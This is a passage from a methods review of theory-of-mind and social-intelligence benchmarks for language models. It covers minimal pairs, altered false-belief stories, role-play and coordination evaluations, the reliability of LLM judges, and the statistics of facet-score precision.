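A minimal pair is two items that differ in one detail, which reverses the correct answer. In the second version of the umbrella story, Anna watches Ben move the umbrella to the car, so she will look for it there. Earlier results from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of such stories, show why both versions are necessary, and De Haan and colleagues reproduce those results.

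| Share correct | Character has a false belief | Character has a true belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5% | 90.0% | 58.8% |

If the test had only false-belief stories, o1-preview would look flawless. Its low score on true-belief stories suggests that it often answered as if the character were mistaken. QwQ, by contrast, seems to have tended to answer with the object's real location. o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 have almost identical averages, which don't show how the two models differ.

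The wording of a pair also has to make shortcuts fail. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a small model that scored 94% when a story mentioned only one colour, so that it could answer correctly by copying that colour. When the story mentioned two, the model scored 28%, well below the 50% expected from choosing between them at random. The study also varies the order of the clauses so that repeating the last colour mentioned doesn't work.

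Finally, an unfamiliar setting makes a memorised story less useful. Changing the names and objects is a first step. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items with the same logic as the published ones, and GPT-4 did about as well on them, so it had not merely memorised the wording, though it could still have learned the plot. A more demanding item drops the moved object. Anna and Ben have agreed to meet at a museum's main entrance, and only Anna has read that the entrance is closed. The question is where Anna should wait for Ben, and the correct answer is the closed entrance, because he will go there.

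In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn that companies may keep updating a closed model on the new items it has failed, which raises its score without giving it a more general ability. They recommend testing open models that stay fixed.

### Ullman's altered stories

The best-known minimal pairs in this field date from early 2023. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 solved standard false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the ending of a sentence about what she believes is in the bag.

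Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details that should have changed the answer, including in a story where John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
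| A friend has told Sam that it holds popcorn, and she believes him | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks it is on the first one | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
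| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a program gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. The last alteration supports his suspicion particularly well because it adds no physical puzzle, yet GPT-3.5 answered as though Mark had forgotten his own actions.

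The other results are harder to interpret. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn by 58% to 36% when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. An earlier draft of the paper had reported the opposite, apparently because the prompt contained a double space. If an extra space can reverse an answer, testing each alteration with only one wording is not enough. Ullman also acknowledged that some of the failures might come from misunderstanding the scene or the difference between "in" and "on".

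Ullman had assumed that his alterations would be trivial for people, but when Strachan and colleagues gave them to 757 people, the participants failed on half of them. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, point out that the models still did significantly worse than people. They now recommend that test builders state what an item demands besides social reasoning, add controls for those demands, and measure human performance instead of assuming it.

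### What the transparent container tests

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) studied the transparent-container variation by adding one missing inference at a time. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers per story for each wording. The model chose between the real contents and the food on the label, so guessing would score 50%.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
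|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She also recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

The last two wordings check whether any extra sentence, or any mention of a mental state, would have helped as much. Neither did.

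Keller and Eisenmann take these results as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited model of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. They suggest that a system that learned only from language has trouble inferring what a transparent bag reveals. The results only partly support this. Explaining that anyone could see inside made no difference, so the meaning of "transparent" was probably not the main obstacle. GPT-4 improved most when the story stated that the woman recognised what she saw.

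Going from "she looks at it" to "she knows what it is" requires an inference about a person, which Pi and colleagues consider arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. In SocialArena, it would probably fall under percepts, which are listed separately from beliefs. The error may therefore still be social but belong to a different facet. If so, training GPT-4 to represent false beliefs would target the wrong problem, and so would teaching it about transparent plastic.

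The successful wording also nearly gives away the answer, since a woman who recognises ice cream presumably believes that it is ice cream. GPT-4's 90% score shows that it can use such a belief once the story supplies it. GPT-3.5 stayed near chance even with this wording, so it probably had another problem as well.

Some evidence from inside models also suggests that they can represent characters' beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models. The classifiers could decode a character's belief separately from what was actually true. The experiment doesn't show that the models use the belief when they answer.

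### Reasoning models and new alterations

De Haan and colleagues tested whether models that reason before answering still fail on such alterations. Because Ullman's stories were public, they wrote new ones on the same principles. They report results for seven alterations, each with one story and two questions. They gave half marks if the model's reasoning was partly correct or if it corrected a mistake when asked to explain.

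The reasoning models did well on five of the seven. Claude earned all 10 points, and Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 earned between 8.5 and 9. Claude earned 7 with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that the label would override Jake's memory, but it corrected itself when asked why.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find, and probably doesn't give them a new kind of social ability. Claude's self-correction fits this view. But one story per alteration and one model tested with and without reasoning are too little evidence to show how large the benefit is.

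No model fully passed the other two alterations, the transparent containers and the change from "in" to "on". GPT-5 got half marks on the first, and every other score was zero. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a reader to picture the scene. In the "on" story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu returns, unaware of the move, and the model must say where he will look for the flower. Claude wrongly chose the chest and called the story "a classic false belief task", which suggests that it had matched the story to a familiar plot.

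But the chest is a defensible answer. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room when he comes back. The new story omits this, so Adu might well go to the chest before noticing the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues didn't give the new stories to people, so the zeros could reflect either a weakness shared by all the models or a debatable answer key.

Human scores also change how to interpret more recent results. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) uses nested-belief questions that a model can't answer correctly by ignoring a level of belief. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.0% on first-order questions to 32.5% on fourth-order ones. In a small pilot, people scored 6.7% on the fourth-order questions, compared with 41.7% on control questions where ignoring a level still gave the right answer. They couldn't reread the stories, so memory probably accounts for part of their difficulty. A low score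 on such questions would be poor evidence that a model is socially weak by human standards.

### A game without a familiar story

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) replaced the story with a coordination game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon see "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected choice depends on who knows what, and the prompt tells both players this.

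| Condition | What the players know | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession | Stitches, which suits both |
| Asymmetric | Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel, since the surgeon can't guess that the partner is a tailor |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle, which favours neither |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played 90 games, using 10 sets of words in each of the three conditions with each of three prompts. The prompts asked for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning about what the partner knew. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

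Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all the symmetric and asymmetric games. Most other models chose it in fewer than half of the symmetric games and about 20–30% of the asymmetric ones. The usual mistake in the asymmetric games was for the tailor to choose "fabric" or "stitches", overlooking the surgeon's ignorance. In the zero-knowledge games, most models reached 10–30% when the prompt told them to consider the partner's knowledge. Without that instruction, nearly all failed, and even Gemini struggled.

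The game's words, goal and answer format stay the same while the players' knowledge changes. If a model did well in the symmetric games and badly in the asymmetric ones, a misread format would therefore be an unlikely cause. But most of the models already did badly in the symmetric games, so their further decline is hard to attribute to poor social inference alone.

The game also requires players to know which words others associate with a profession and to see, for example, that "server" connects a chef with a software engineer. They need a strategy for coordinating as well as an idea of what the partner knows. Rocca and colleagues found many failed games in which the model had tracked both players' knowledge correctly.

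The zero-knowledge answer is debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list could guess that the partner is a surgeon, and the surgeon could likewise guess that the partner is a tailor. Both might then sensibly choose "stitches", which wins the game but doesn't count as the expected answer. Conversely, a model could choose "bicycle" just because it is the odd word out, without considering anyone's knowledge.

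Gemini's lead warrants some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the words and graded the models' reasoning. Each model played only 10 games for each combination of condition and prompt, and two of the 10 word sets pair a tailor with a surgeon and use almost the same words. Rocca and colleagues call the work a pilot and plan to test human pairs.

Two more controls would make a failure easier to interpret. One would ask each player directly whether the partner knows its profession. The other would replace the surgeon with a program that always chooses the most surgical word. A tailor that chose "scalpel" with the program and "fabric" with the surgeon would understand the game but fail to predict a partner's choice from what the partner knows. Without these controls, the game is good evidence that success on familiar stories doesn't carry over to a new task, but weaker evidence about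 why.

### Reading the main and control answers together

The table below applies to patterns that recur over several stories, since one story may have a flaw of its own.

| Answers to the social items | Answers to the controls | Does this support a facet-level diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Factual questions also wrong | No. The model may have lost track of events, so supply a record of them and test again |
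| Wrong | Factual questions right, matched non-social version wrong | No. The difficulty is probably more general |
| Wrong | Right when the question or format changes | No. Caution or a misread instruction is more likely |
| Wrong | Right when the story supplies a missing physical fact | No. The model lacked physical knowledge |
| Wrong | Right when the story states what a person notices or recognises | Yes, but the weak facet may be inferring knowledge from perception, not representing beliefs |
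| Wrong | Many people also choose the model's answer | No. Check the key and the conventions it assumes |
| Wrong | Factual questions and non-social version right, and people agree with the key | Yes. This is the best evidence of a weakness in the facet |
| Right | Wrong when one detail reverses the correct answer | No. A fixed habit or a cue in the wording may explain the success |
| Right | Reversed version right, unfamiliar setting wrong | Not yet. The model may depend on a familiar plot, or the new setting may add other demands |
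| Right | Reversed version and unfamiliar setting also right | Yes. This supports calling the facet a strength |

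## Diagnosing failures in live conversation

In a written test, a control can change one detail of a story and leave the rest alone, but a live conversation doesn't allow this because each remark affects what the other person says next. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Maya asking her colleague Leo for a hand with tomorrow's client pitch. She can present it herself and only wants him to look over her slides, but he reassures her that he'll take over.

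If Leo ends up giving the presentation, both speakers contributed to the misunderstanding, since he didn't ask what she meant and she didn't correct him. Once Leo believes he is presenting, it is sensible for him to start rehearsing and ask about the client. A benchmark that marked each of those later remarks as wrong would count one misreading as several weaknesses.

Long interactions are another cause of failure. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) has models role-play pairs of characters through chains of 40 scenes, with a record of the earlier scenes. Every model became less believable and less successful at its goals as the chain went on. Some confused the current scene with a previous one or took on the other character's personality. A low score in the thirtieth scene may therefore come from the length of the record rather than the social difficulty of that scene.

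### What SOTOPIA's seven scores describe

SOTOPIA, the role-play environment with the antique chair, rates each character on seven scales after the conversation ends.

| Score | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | How natural it was, and how true to its role |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much relevant information it gained |
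| Relationship | −5 to 5 | The effect on the relationship |
| Material benefits | −5 to 5 | Financial and other material gains or losses |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it protected private information |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke social or legal rules |

Most of these seven scores measure results that the partner helps to produce. A talkative partner raises a model's knowledge score even if the model never asks a question. The secret and social-rules scores record only violations, so a model that hardly speaks can get full marks on both. Believability comes closest to measuring an ability, but it combines natural speech with staying in role. Averaging the seven scores hides even more, because a model loses the same ten points for giving away a serious secret as for achieving none of its goal instead of all of it.

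A quiz after a conversation can test whether a model understood the other characters, separately from whether it achieved its goal. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,225 scenarios built from film and television scripts. In one, Emily wants to persuade Jordan to stay at the company, while Jordan has private thoughts about her future there. Afterwards, the model playing Emily answers multiple-choice questions about what the other characters kept to themselves. If the model fails to persuade Jordan and also gets these questions wrong, it probably misread her. If it answers correctly, it more likely failed because of what it said, although it may have worked out Jordan's thoughts too late to use them.

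Mou and colleagues also ask the character, the other characters and an outside judge whether each goal was achieved. Comparing the answers can reveal a cause that a single rating would miss. For example, if a character believes he has apologised but nobody else thinks so, he has misjudged how he came across.

### Checking the plan as well as the conversation

Kang and colleagues' benchmark, HICO-Bench, has 180 scenarios in which two characters must agree on something practical, such as how to split a bill. Each knows facts that the other doesn't. When they finish talking, each separately records the plan. A program checks whether the two records match and whether the plan meets both characters' private conditions. An LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) checks whether the conversation supports the plan.

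Each scenario adapts the minimal pair to conversation, with two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend the pitch. No plan is right in both versions, so a model that always makes the same offer must fail at least one of them.

Kang and colleagues tested 13 models in 240 conversations each, always with Qwen3-8B as the partner. Four of the results were:

| Model | Workable plan | Conversation supports plan | Both | Goal rating |
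|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 7.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% | 56.7% | 52.1% | 9.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 9.54 |

The last column is SOTOPIA's goal score. Luna scored slightly higher than Gemini on it, even though Luna passed both checks far less often. Across all the models, 36% of conversations with a goal rating of 8 or more failed at least one check, so the goal score doesn't reliably measure the outcome, let alone an ability. The relationship score is no better here, since the three models that passed both checks most often were among the four with the lowest relationship ratings. This may be because pointing out an obstacle is less pleasant than agreeing.

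Using two checks helps locate a failure. In one scenario, Finley and Harper want to use the same table at times that don't overlap. Qwen3-8B, playing Finley, said the times overlapped, and its partner accepted this. Both still recorded a workable booking, so the program passed the plan, and only the check on the conversation caught the mistake.

Kang and colleagues also tried to separate a lack of information from other difficulties. They had Qwen3-8B attempt 48 tasks with and without conversation, and with the private facts hidden or revealed. The table shows how often the plan was workable.

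| | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts hidden | 10.4% | 60.4% |
| Private facts revealed | 41.7% | 72.9% |

In ordinary conversation with hidden facts, 39.6% of the plans failed. Revealing the facts reduced this to 27.1%. Failing to ask for or share information therefore seems to explain about a third of the failures, while the rest occurred even when the model had all the facts. The exact share is uncertain because there were only 48 tasks and the difference amounts to six plans.

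HICO-Bench also comes close to giving an error profile for a whole conversation. An LLM judge rates three abilities from 0 to 10 and cites the numbers of the turns that support each rating.

| Rating | What it covers | How Leo could lose marks |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gap management | Dealing with what one doesn't know | He commits himself before finding out whether Maya can attend |
| Grounded understanding | Interpreting correctly what others have said | Maya says she can attend, and he still thinks she can't |
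| Informed action | Making proposals that fit the known facts | He knows she can attend and offers to take over anyway |

These distinctions are useful, but the ratings barely reflect them. Every model except Qwen3-8B averaged between 8.85 and 9.84 on all three ratings, and each of those models' three averages were within 0.21 of one another. Luna scored above 9.5 on each rating but failed nearly half its tasks. The judge may have been rewarding fluent, cooperative conversation in general. Turn numbers make a rating easier for a person to check but don't ensure that it's correct. Kang and colleagues describe these ratings as exploratory and exclude them from their main measure.

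### Writing the partner's lines in advance

SocialEval removes the partner's influence by fixing what the partner says. Zhou and colleagues hired screenwriters to write 153 branching scripts, including one about a boy trying to escape bullying. The model plays the main character and, at each fork, chooses from about two remarks, each leading to a different episode. Scripts have an average of 9.5 plot lines, of which 1.4 end with the goal achieved.

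Each remark also has a label for the interpersonal ability it displays, such as persuasion. The labels come from a psychological inventory of 32 abilities. In a separate test of 2,493 multiple-choice questions, the model picks the remark that displays a given ability. A developer can therefore compare how well a model recognises an ability with how well it uses that ability to reach a goal.

The best model on the Chinese version, DeepSeek-R1, achieved 47.1% of the goals, compared with 61.8% for the average person. The gap was much smaller on the ability questions (77.6% versus 80.2%). The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between the two gaps is still informative, because recognising a persuasive remark is different from knowing when persuasion will work.

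Part of the contrast may come from errors compounding. If a goal takes three correct choices in a row, someone who chooses correctly 85% of the time will reach it 61% of the time, while someone who chooses correctly 78% of the time will reach it only 47% of the time. A seven-point gap per choice becomes a 14-point gap in the result. Comparing choices at individual decision points would avoid this. Zhou and colleagues did so for scripts in which people succeeded and models failed, and found the models' preference for positive behaviour that way.

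A model may also fail to achieve a goal because it is unwilling to pursue it. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched people in scripts about cooperation (57.8% vs. 60.0%) but fell far behind in "induction" scripts, where the main character's goal harms other people's interests (26.9% vs. 65.0%). There are only ten induction scripts, so the gap may not be real. Even if it is, the model might be able to manipulate people but have been trained not to.

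Fixed scripts also restrict what the model can say. When larger models wrote their own next remark, annotators found it similar to one of the scripted options only about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model would have taken the conversation in a direction the script doesn't cover.

### Recording predictions during a game

*Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) lets models talk freely but records more of what happens before each action. In every round of a game, players exchange messages in pairs, privately predict what the others will do, and then act. Eight models played 928 games of five kinds, with two to five players per game. In one kind, the players share a fishery and each decides how many tonnes to catch without exhausting the stock.

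Suppose a player catches little and the others take nearly everything. If it had predicted restraint, it misjudged them. If it had predicted greed, it either failed to use the prediction or knowingly put the stock first. Its messages may also have had no effect on anyone. Shoresh and colleagues turn these records into seven measures:

| Measure | How they obtain it |
|---|---|
| Theory of mind | How accurately the player predicts others' actions |
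| Transparency | How accurately others predict the player's actions |
| Assertiveness | How far its actions impose costs on others |
| Influence | An LLM judge rates how much its messages changed others' reasoning and actions |
| Amenability | The judge rates how much others' messages changed the player's own |
| Planning | The judge rates how far ahead its reasoning looks |
| Learning | The judge rates what it learned from earlier rounds |

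Shoresh and colleagues then tested how well these measures predict which of two players does better, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single overall rating for each model scored 0.67. The seven measures scored 0.75, or 0.82 when their weights could vary by game. Influence and transparency mattered most, and theory of mind and planning least. They conclude that social intelligence can be divided into several factors.

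The comparison favours the seven measures, however, because they come from the same match whose result they predict. Knowing how much fish a player took in a match helps a lot in predicting its score, and the overall rating lacks such information. Shoresh and colleagues also tried giving each model several fixed abilities instead of one rating, but this predicted results hardly any better, at 0.67 to 0.70. Their evidence therefore supports explanations of particular matches more strongly than it supports a stable profile of a model's abilities.

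The models' profiles were somewhat consistent. Across different types and sizes of game, a model's profiles on the seven measures correlated at 0.28 on average, while those of different models correlated at about zero. This consistency is real but weak, so a model's profile from the fishery would be a poor guide to how it behaves when forming alliances. Profiles averaged over all the games were much steadier, correlating at 0.8 when Shoresh and colleagues changed the background story, for example from cowboys to pirates.

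Some of the measures still depend on the partner. One player's theory-of-mind score is the other's transparency score, so a good predictor scores poorly against an erratic opponent. Shoresh and colleagues partly solved this problem for the overall ratings by also comparing models that had played separate games against identical opponents. A theory-of-mind score based only on such games would be easier to interpret.

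The LLM judge adds further uncertainty. Shoresh and colleagues checked it only against another model. On a scale from 0 to 3, the two gave the same score 54% of the time and came within one point 81% of the time. Random scores would come within one point 62.5% of the time.

### Turning real failures into test items

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, start with failures that have already happened. Their material is a public collection of records from teams of language models that work together on tasks such as writing software. They selected 242 records labelled as misalignment between agents and kept a record only if it met four conditions:

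1. Another agent has a role, knowledge, a belief or an intention that a reader can identify.
2. The acting agent fails to take this into account.
3. The record contains enough evidence to identify a better action.
4. A writer can construct a reasonably clear question and answer.

Only 39 records (16%) passed. In one, a supervising agent was dealing with passwords, but the agent working with Spotify needed an access token. The resulting item contains the conversation up to the mistake and a question about what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should provide instead.

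The rejected records show that many failures that look like poor teamwork have no clear social cause. In a record that Ishfaq and Melo classed as ambiguous, a user asked for a program with a text interface and an agent built a graphical one, seemingly ignoring the request. The system's settings had specified a graphical interface, and training the agent to understand its partners better would not have changed them.

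Some of the 39 items may not test social ability either. In one, a coding agent writes a daily schedule in the wrong format, and the model being tested must say which format is valid and what the testing agent should check. A model could answer most of this from technical knowledge without considering what either agent knows. A control with questions about the format alone would show how often this happens. Also, 36 of the 39 items come from a single software framework, so they cover a narrow range of failures. Ishfaq and Melo call ToMAS a pilot, and when they tried training a small model on the items, it barely changed.

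### People judging one reply at a time

SocialArena has human judges but limits the conversation to a single reply. In one of its 5,702 scenarios, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet for coffee. Alex's new company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is short of staff and he has been answering emails at 2 a.m. Two anonymous models each write Alex's private thoughts and then his next reply. At least three annotators compare the two models' outputs, choosing A, B, "both good" or "both poor".

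Annotators make this choice nine times. Seven of the choices are each about one mental state in SocialArena's definition, such as beliefs, one is about the thinking as a whole, and one is about the reply. Annotators must also explain each choice by citing something specific. In a pilot, they struggled to find the relevant passages in free-form thoughts, so the models now have to sort their thoughts by mental state. Wang and colleagues collected 17,676 votes.

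This format diagnoses failures more directly than SOTOPIA's goal score does. One model might recognise that Jamie is questioning his own career and still have Alex boast about his funding. Another might wrongly conclude that Jamie is jealous but still have Alex say something kind.

But the nine judgements are not fully independent. Under the guidelines, annotators should credit a correct inference only if it leads to noticeably better behaviour, so a model that understands Jamie but replies badly may lose credit for its understanding too. Models also choose up to four mental states to discuss, so they can leave out the ones they find difficult.

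Limiting the test to one reply keeps later turns and the partner's reactions from affecting the score, but SocialArena therefore can't test whether a model would notice Jamie going quiet after a clumsy remark and try to make amends. Wang and colleagues chose single replies partly because longer conversations cost more to annotate, and they plan to add them later.

### Whether language models can be the judges

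Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators. To test whether language models could do the annotation, they compared four models' judgements with those of experts on 152 samples. Random guessing among the four possible labels would be right 25% of the time.

| Judge | Same label as the experts | Matching critique |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 83.55% | 76.32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.74% | 15.79% |
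| Kimi K2.5 | 44.73% | 18.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.08% | 20.39% |
| Qwen3-Max | 42.76% | 25.00% |

The sample is too small to rank the four models, but the gap between them and people is far too large to be chance. The human figure may somewhat overstate human performance. In the main data, all three annotators agreed on 39% of the samples and two of the three agreed on another 53%, so any two annotators gave the same label about 57% of the time. Matching a reference label that three experts have cross-checked is easier than matching one other person. But the models had the same advantage and still did much worse.

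The critiques matter more for diagnosis. A ranking can still be right when many labels are wrong if the errors affect all models equally, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. An error profile also depends on the reason for each judgement, so it will be wrong if a judge prefers the correct reply but identifies the wrong fault in the other. The matching rule is strict, since a judge gets no credit for a valid point that differs from the experts'. But human annotators were scored by the same rule, and their critiques matched at least three times as often.

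Other studies have found LLM judges adequate. According to Goel and Zhu, the original SOTOPIA study concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human judges on the seven scales. Goel and Zhu also used GPT-4 as a judge, but when they read the transcripts, they found that it overrated believability late in their chains of scenes. They added eight yes/no questions for it to answer, such as whether a character repeated sentences or stalled. In a manual check of 100 cases per question, GPT-4's answers were right 78% to 90% of the time. Two human experts agreed with Kang and colleagues' judge 82% of the time on whether a conversation supported the recorded plan.

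These results are compatible with SocialArena's because the questions are so different. Whether a character repeated a sentence is a yes/no question that can be answered from the transcript, while which of two replies shows more social intelligence is a matter of opinion, with four possible labels. A profile graded by a language model is therefore more credible if built from narrow questions whose answers a person could check against the transcript.

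Even on narrow questions, one judge may be stricter than another. Kang and colleagues had a second model, Kimi-K3, repeat 240 of the checks on whether the conversation supported the plan. It agreed with the first judge, Qwen3.8-Max, 90% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, Kimi passed a conversation that Qwen had failed, so Kimi passed 40% overall and Qwen 30%. Using one judge throughout avoids this discrepancy, but that judge may still be more lenient on some facets than on others, which would make those facets look like strengths. To detect this, a benchmark's builders would have to compare the judge's verdicts with people's separately for each facet.

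## How many items a facet score needs

A facet score is based on a sample of the possible items for that facet, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample.

### The standard error of a facet score

Suppose a model would get a share p of all possible items for a facet right, and each item earns 1 or 0. The average squared distance of an item's mark from p is the variance:

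p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and p:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 43% correct, a score based on 12 items has a standard error of √(0.43 × 0.57 / 12) = 0.143, or about 14 percentage points. Roughly 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy, so the margin is about 28 points either way. A model that scores 43% might have a true accuracy of 20% or 65%.

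| Items | Example | Standard error at 50% correct | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A very small facet | 35 points | ±69 |
| 4 | Average facet in NICE | 25 | ±49 |
| 12 | Most dimensions in NICE | 14 | ±28 |
| 49 | Average task type in SoMBench | 7 | ±14 |
| 137 | All of NICE | 4 | ±8 |

A margin of 69 points around 50% includes scores below 0% and above 100%, so the approximation fails for very small facets. Counting the possible outcomes works better. A model that can handle half of the possible items for a facet has a one-in-four chance of getting both right when tested on two, and the same chance of getting both wrong. Its profile would therefore show the facet as a perfect strength or a total weakness half the time.

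The formula also assumes that the items are independent. NICE's 12 items on observational imitation share five scenarios, an average of 2.4 items per scenario. If a model's results on items from the same scenario correlate at 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (2.4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.42. The 12 items then give about as precise a score as eight independent items would.

Few benchmark builders sample their items at random. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items. For handwritten items, the margin of error is best read as how much the score would likely change if the same people wrote another set in the same way.

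### Detecting a ten-point gap

Comparing two models takes more items than most people expect. Suppose one model's true score is 50% and the other's is 60%, and each answers its own set of n items. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances, (0.25 + 0.24) / n. An observed gap counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

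n = 2.8² × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 385 items per model

Fewer items are needed if both models answer the same items and are compared item by item, because items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If D is the share of items that exactly one model gets right, D − 0.10² replaces 0.49 in the formula.

| Share of items that only one model gets right | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (the models' answers are unrelated) | 385 |
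| 30% | 228 |
| 20% | 149 |
| 10% (the better model also gets everything the other gets right) | 71 |

Even the last figure is far above 12. At 20% disagreement, the 49 items of an average SoMBench task type would reliably detect a gap of about 17 points.

For the smallest facets, it is better to treat each item that only one of two models gets right as a coin toss. If the models are equally good, the item is equally likely to favour either. Five such items all favour the same model 6.25% of the time, and six do so 3.1% of the time. A facet with fewer than six items therefore can't show a significant difference between two models at the 5% level.

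The two-item gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on observational imitation is very weak evidence that one model is better at it. Even if the models differed on only those two items, equally able models would show a gap that large half the time by chance.

### Reliability and test length

The standard error applies to one model's score, while reliability describes how well a test separates a group of models. Reliability is the share of variation in the models' scores that reflects real differences between them. It is also the expected correlation between their scores on two equivalent versions of the test.

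Making a test k times as long multiplies the variance of the true total by k², because every model's real advantage grows with each item. Chance errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only by a factor of k. The Spearman–Brown formula follows:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the original reliability. If a 12-item scale with a reliability of 0.70 is cut to two items, k is 1/6 and the reliability falls to 0.117 / 0.417 = 0.28.

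| Items | 2 | 4 | 12 | 21 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The 0.70 is an example, and the actual figure depends on which models take the test. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they might in a mix of small and large models, 12 items give a reliability of about 0.66. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same items give about 0.11.

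Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, show how low reliability can lead to a wrong diagnosis. They split the 30 mathematics and 30 science questions from an American exam for prospective primary school teachers into three similar forms, each with 10 questions per subject. On the first form, 6,035 candidates scored in roughly the bottom quarter in science and would have seemed to need extra teaching. On the second form, 34% of these candidates scored above that level, and on the third, 49% did.

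Profiles were even less stable. Of 373 candidates who looked weak in mathematics and strong in science on the first form, only about half scored higher in science than in mathematics on each of the other forms. This is partly because mathematics was the easier subject, but a teacher who sent all 373 to mathematics lessons would often have chosen the wrong subject.

Reliability depends on more than the number of items. Sinharay and colleagues cite a personality questionnaire whose 30 scales have only eight items each but an average reliability of 0.75. Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2017), in *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education*, cite an average of 0.38 for exam subtests with about 19 items. The questions in a personality scale are similar and cover one narrow trait, whereas an exam subject covers many topics. A narrow facet could therefore use fewer items, as long as nobody reads its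 score as a measure of communication in general.

### When the total predicts a facet better

A facet score can be so noisy that the total score is a better guide to the facet. In the teachers' exam, science scores on the first 10-question form correlated at 0.42 with science scores on the second, but at 0.50 with the second form's total for both subjects.

Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding when a subscore is worth reporting. In the version that testing organisations now use, a subscore has to predict the true facet score, the one an endlessly long test would give, better than the total does:

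r_s > ρ² × r_x

The left side is the reliability of the subscore. On the right, r_x is the reliability of the total and ρ is the correlation between the true facet score and the true total. Each side is the proportion of squared error removed by predicting the true facet score, from the subscore on the left and from the total on the right, compared with assuming that everyone is average on the facet. A subscore passes if it is reliable and measures something that the rest of the test doesn't.

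The full teachers' exam, with 30 questions in each of four subjects, includes both outcomes.

| Subject | Prediction from the subscore | Prediction from the total | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |
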